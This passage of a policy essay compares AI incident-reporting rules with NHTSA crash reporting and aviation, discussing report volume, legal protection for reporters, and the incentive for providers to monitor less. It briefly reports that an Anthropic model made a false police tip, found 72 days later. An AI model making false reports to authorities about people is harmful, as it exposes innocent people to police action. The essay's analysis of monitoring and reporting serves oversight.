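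NHTSA expects about 9,574 crash reports and updates a year, each taking two hours and costing $253. The total is about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 for each of 110 companies, which is a small cost for car manufacturers. The same approach would fail for chatbots because it would produce too many reports. If a service has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, its staff would spend 200 hours a day writing 100 reports, and the regulator could not read them all. A better rule would require individual reports for deaths, serious injuries and break-ins, and a monthly count of each type of lesser failure, along with the amount of use.

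NHTSA also found that when several companies reported the same crash, the extra reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. It now generally accepts one report per crash, unless another company has materially different information. For AI incidents, a second report will often be worth having, because the provider knows the model version and the deployer knows what happened to the user.

A company may worry that its report will be used against it in a lawsuit. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has tried to reassure providers of general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation goes further and largely keeps voluntarily reported data out of enforcement. That protection makes sense for near misses and for employees who report their own mistakes. It would be too generous for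 a company whose product has injured somebody, because the injured person may have no other evidence. Lawmakers could bar the use of near-miss reports as proof of fault but still let courts obtain the underlying logs.

Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. A related problem is that every rule described here, including the crash order, starts the clock when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors less has less to report. Anthropic found its model's false police tip 72 days after the event, and a 15-day deadline would have begun only then. A provider that monitored less might never have found the tip, and so might never have had a deadline.

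Fines for late reports don't make providers look for incidents. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will help because it requires monitoring, though only for high-risk systems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, but it sets no minimum standard. A regulator could also require each provider to report its monitoring coverage alongside its incident count, and test the stated coverage by planting failures and checking whether the provider detects them.
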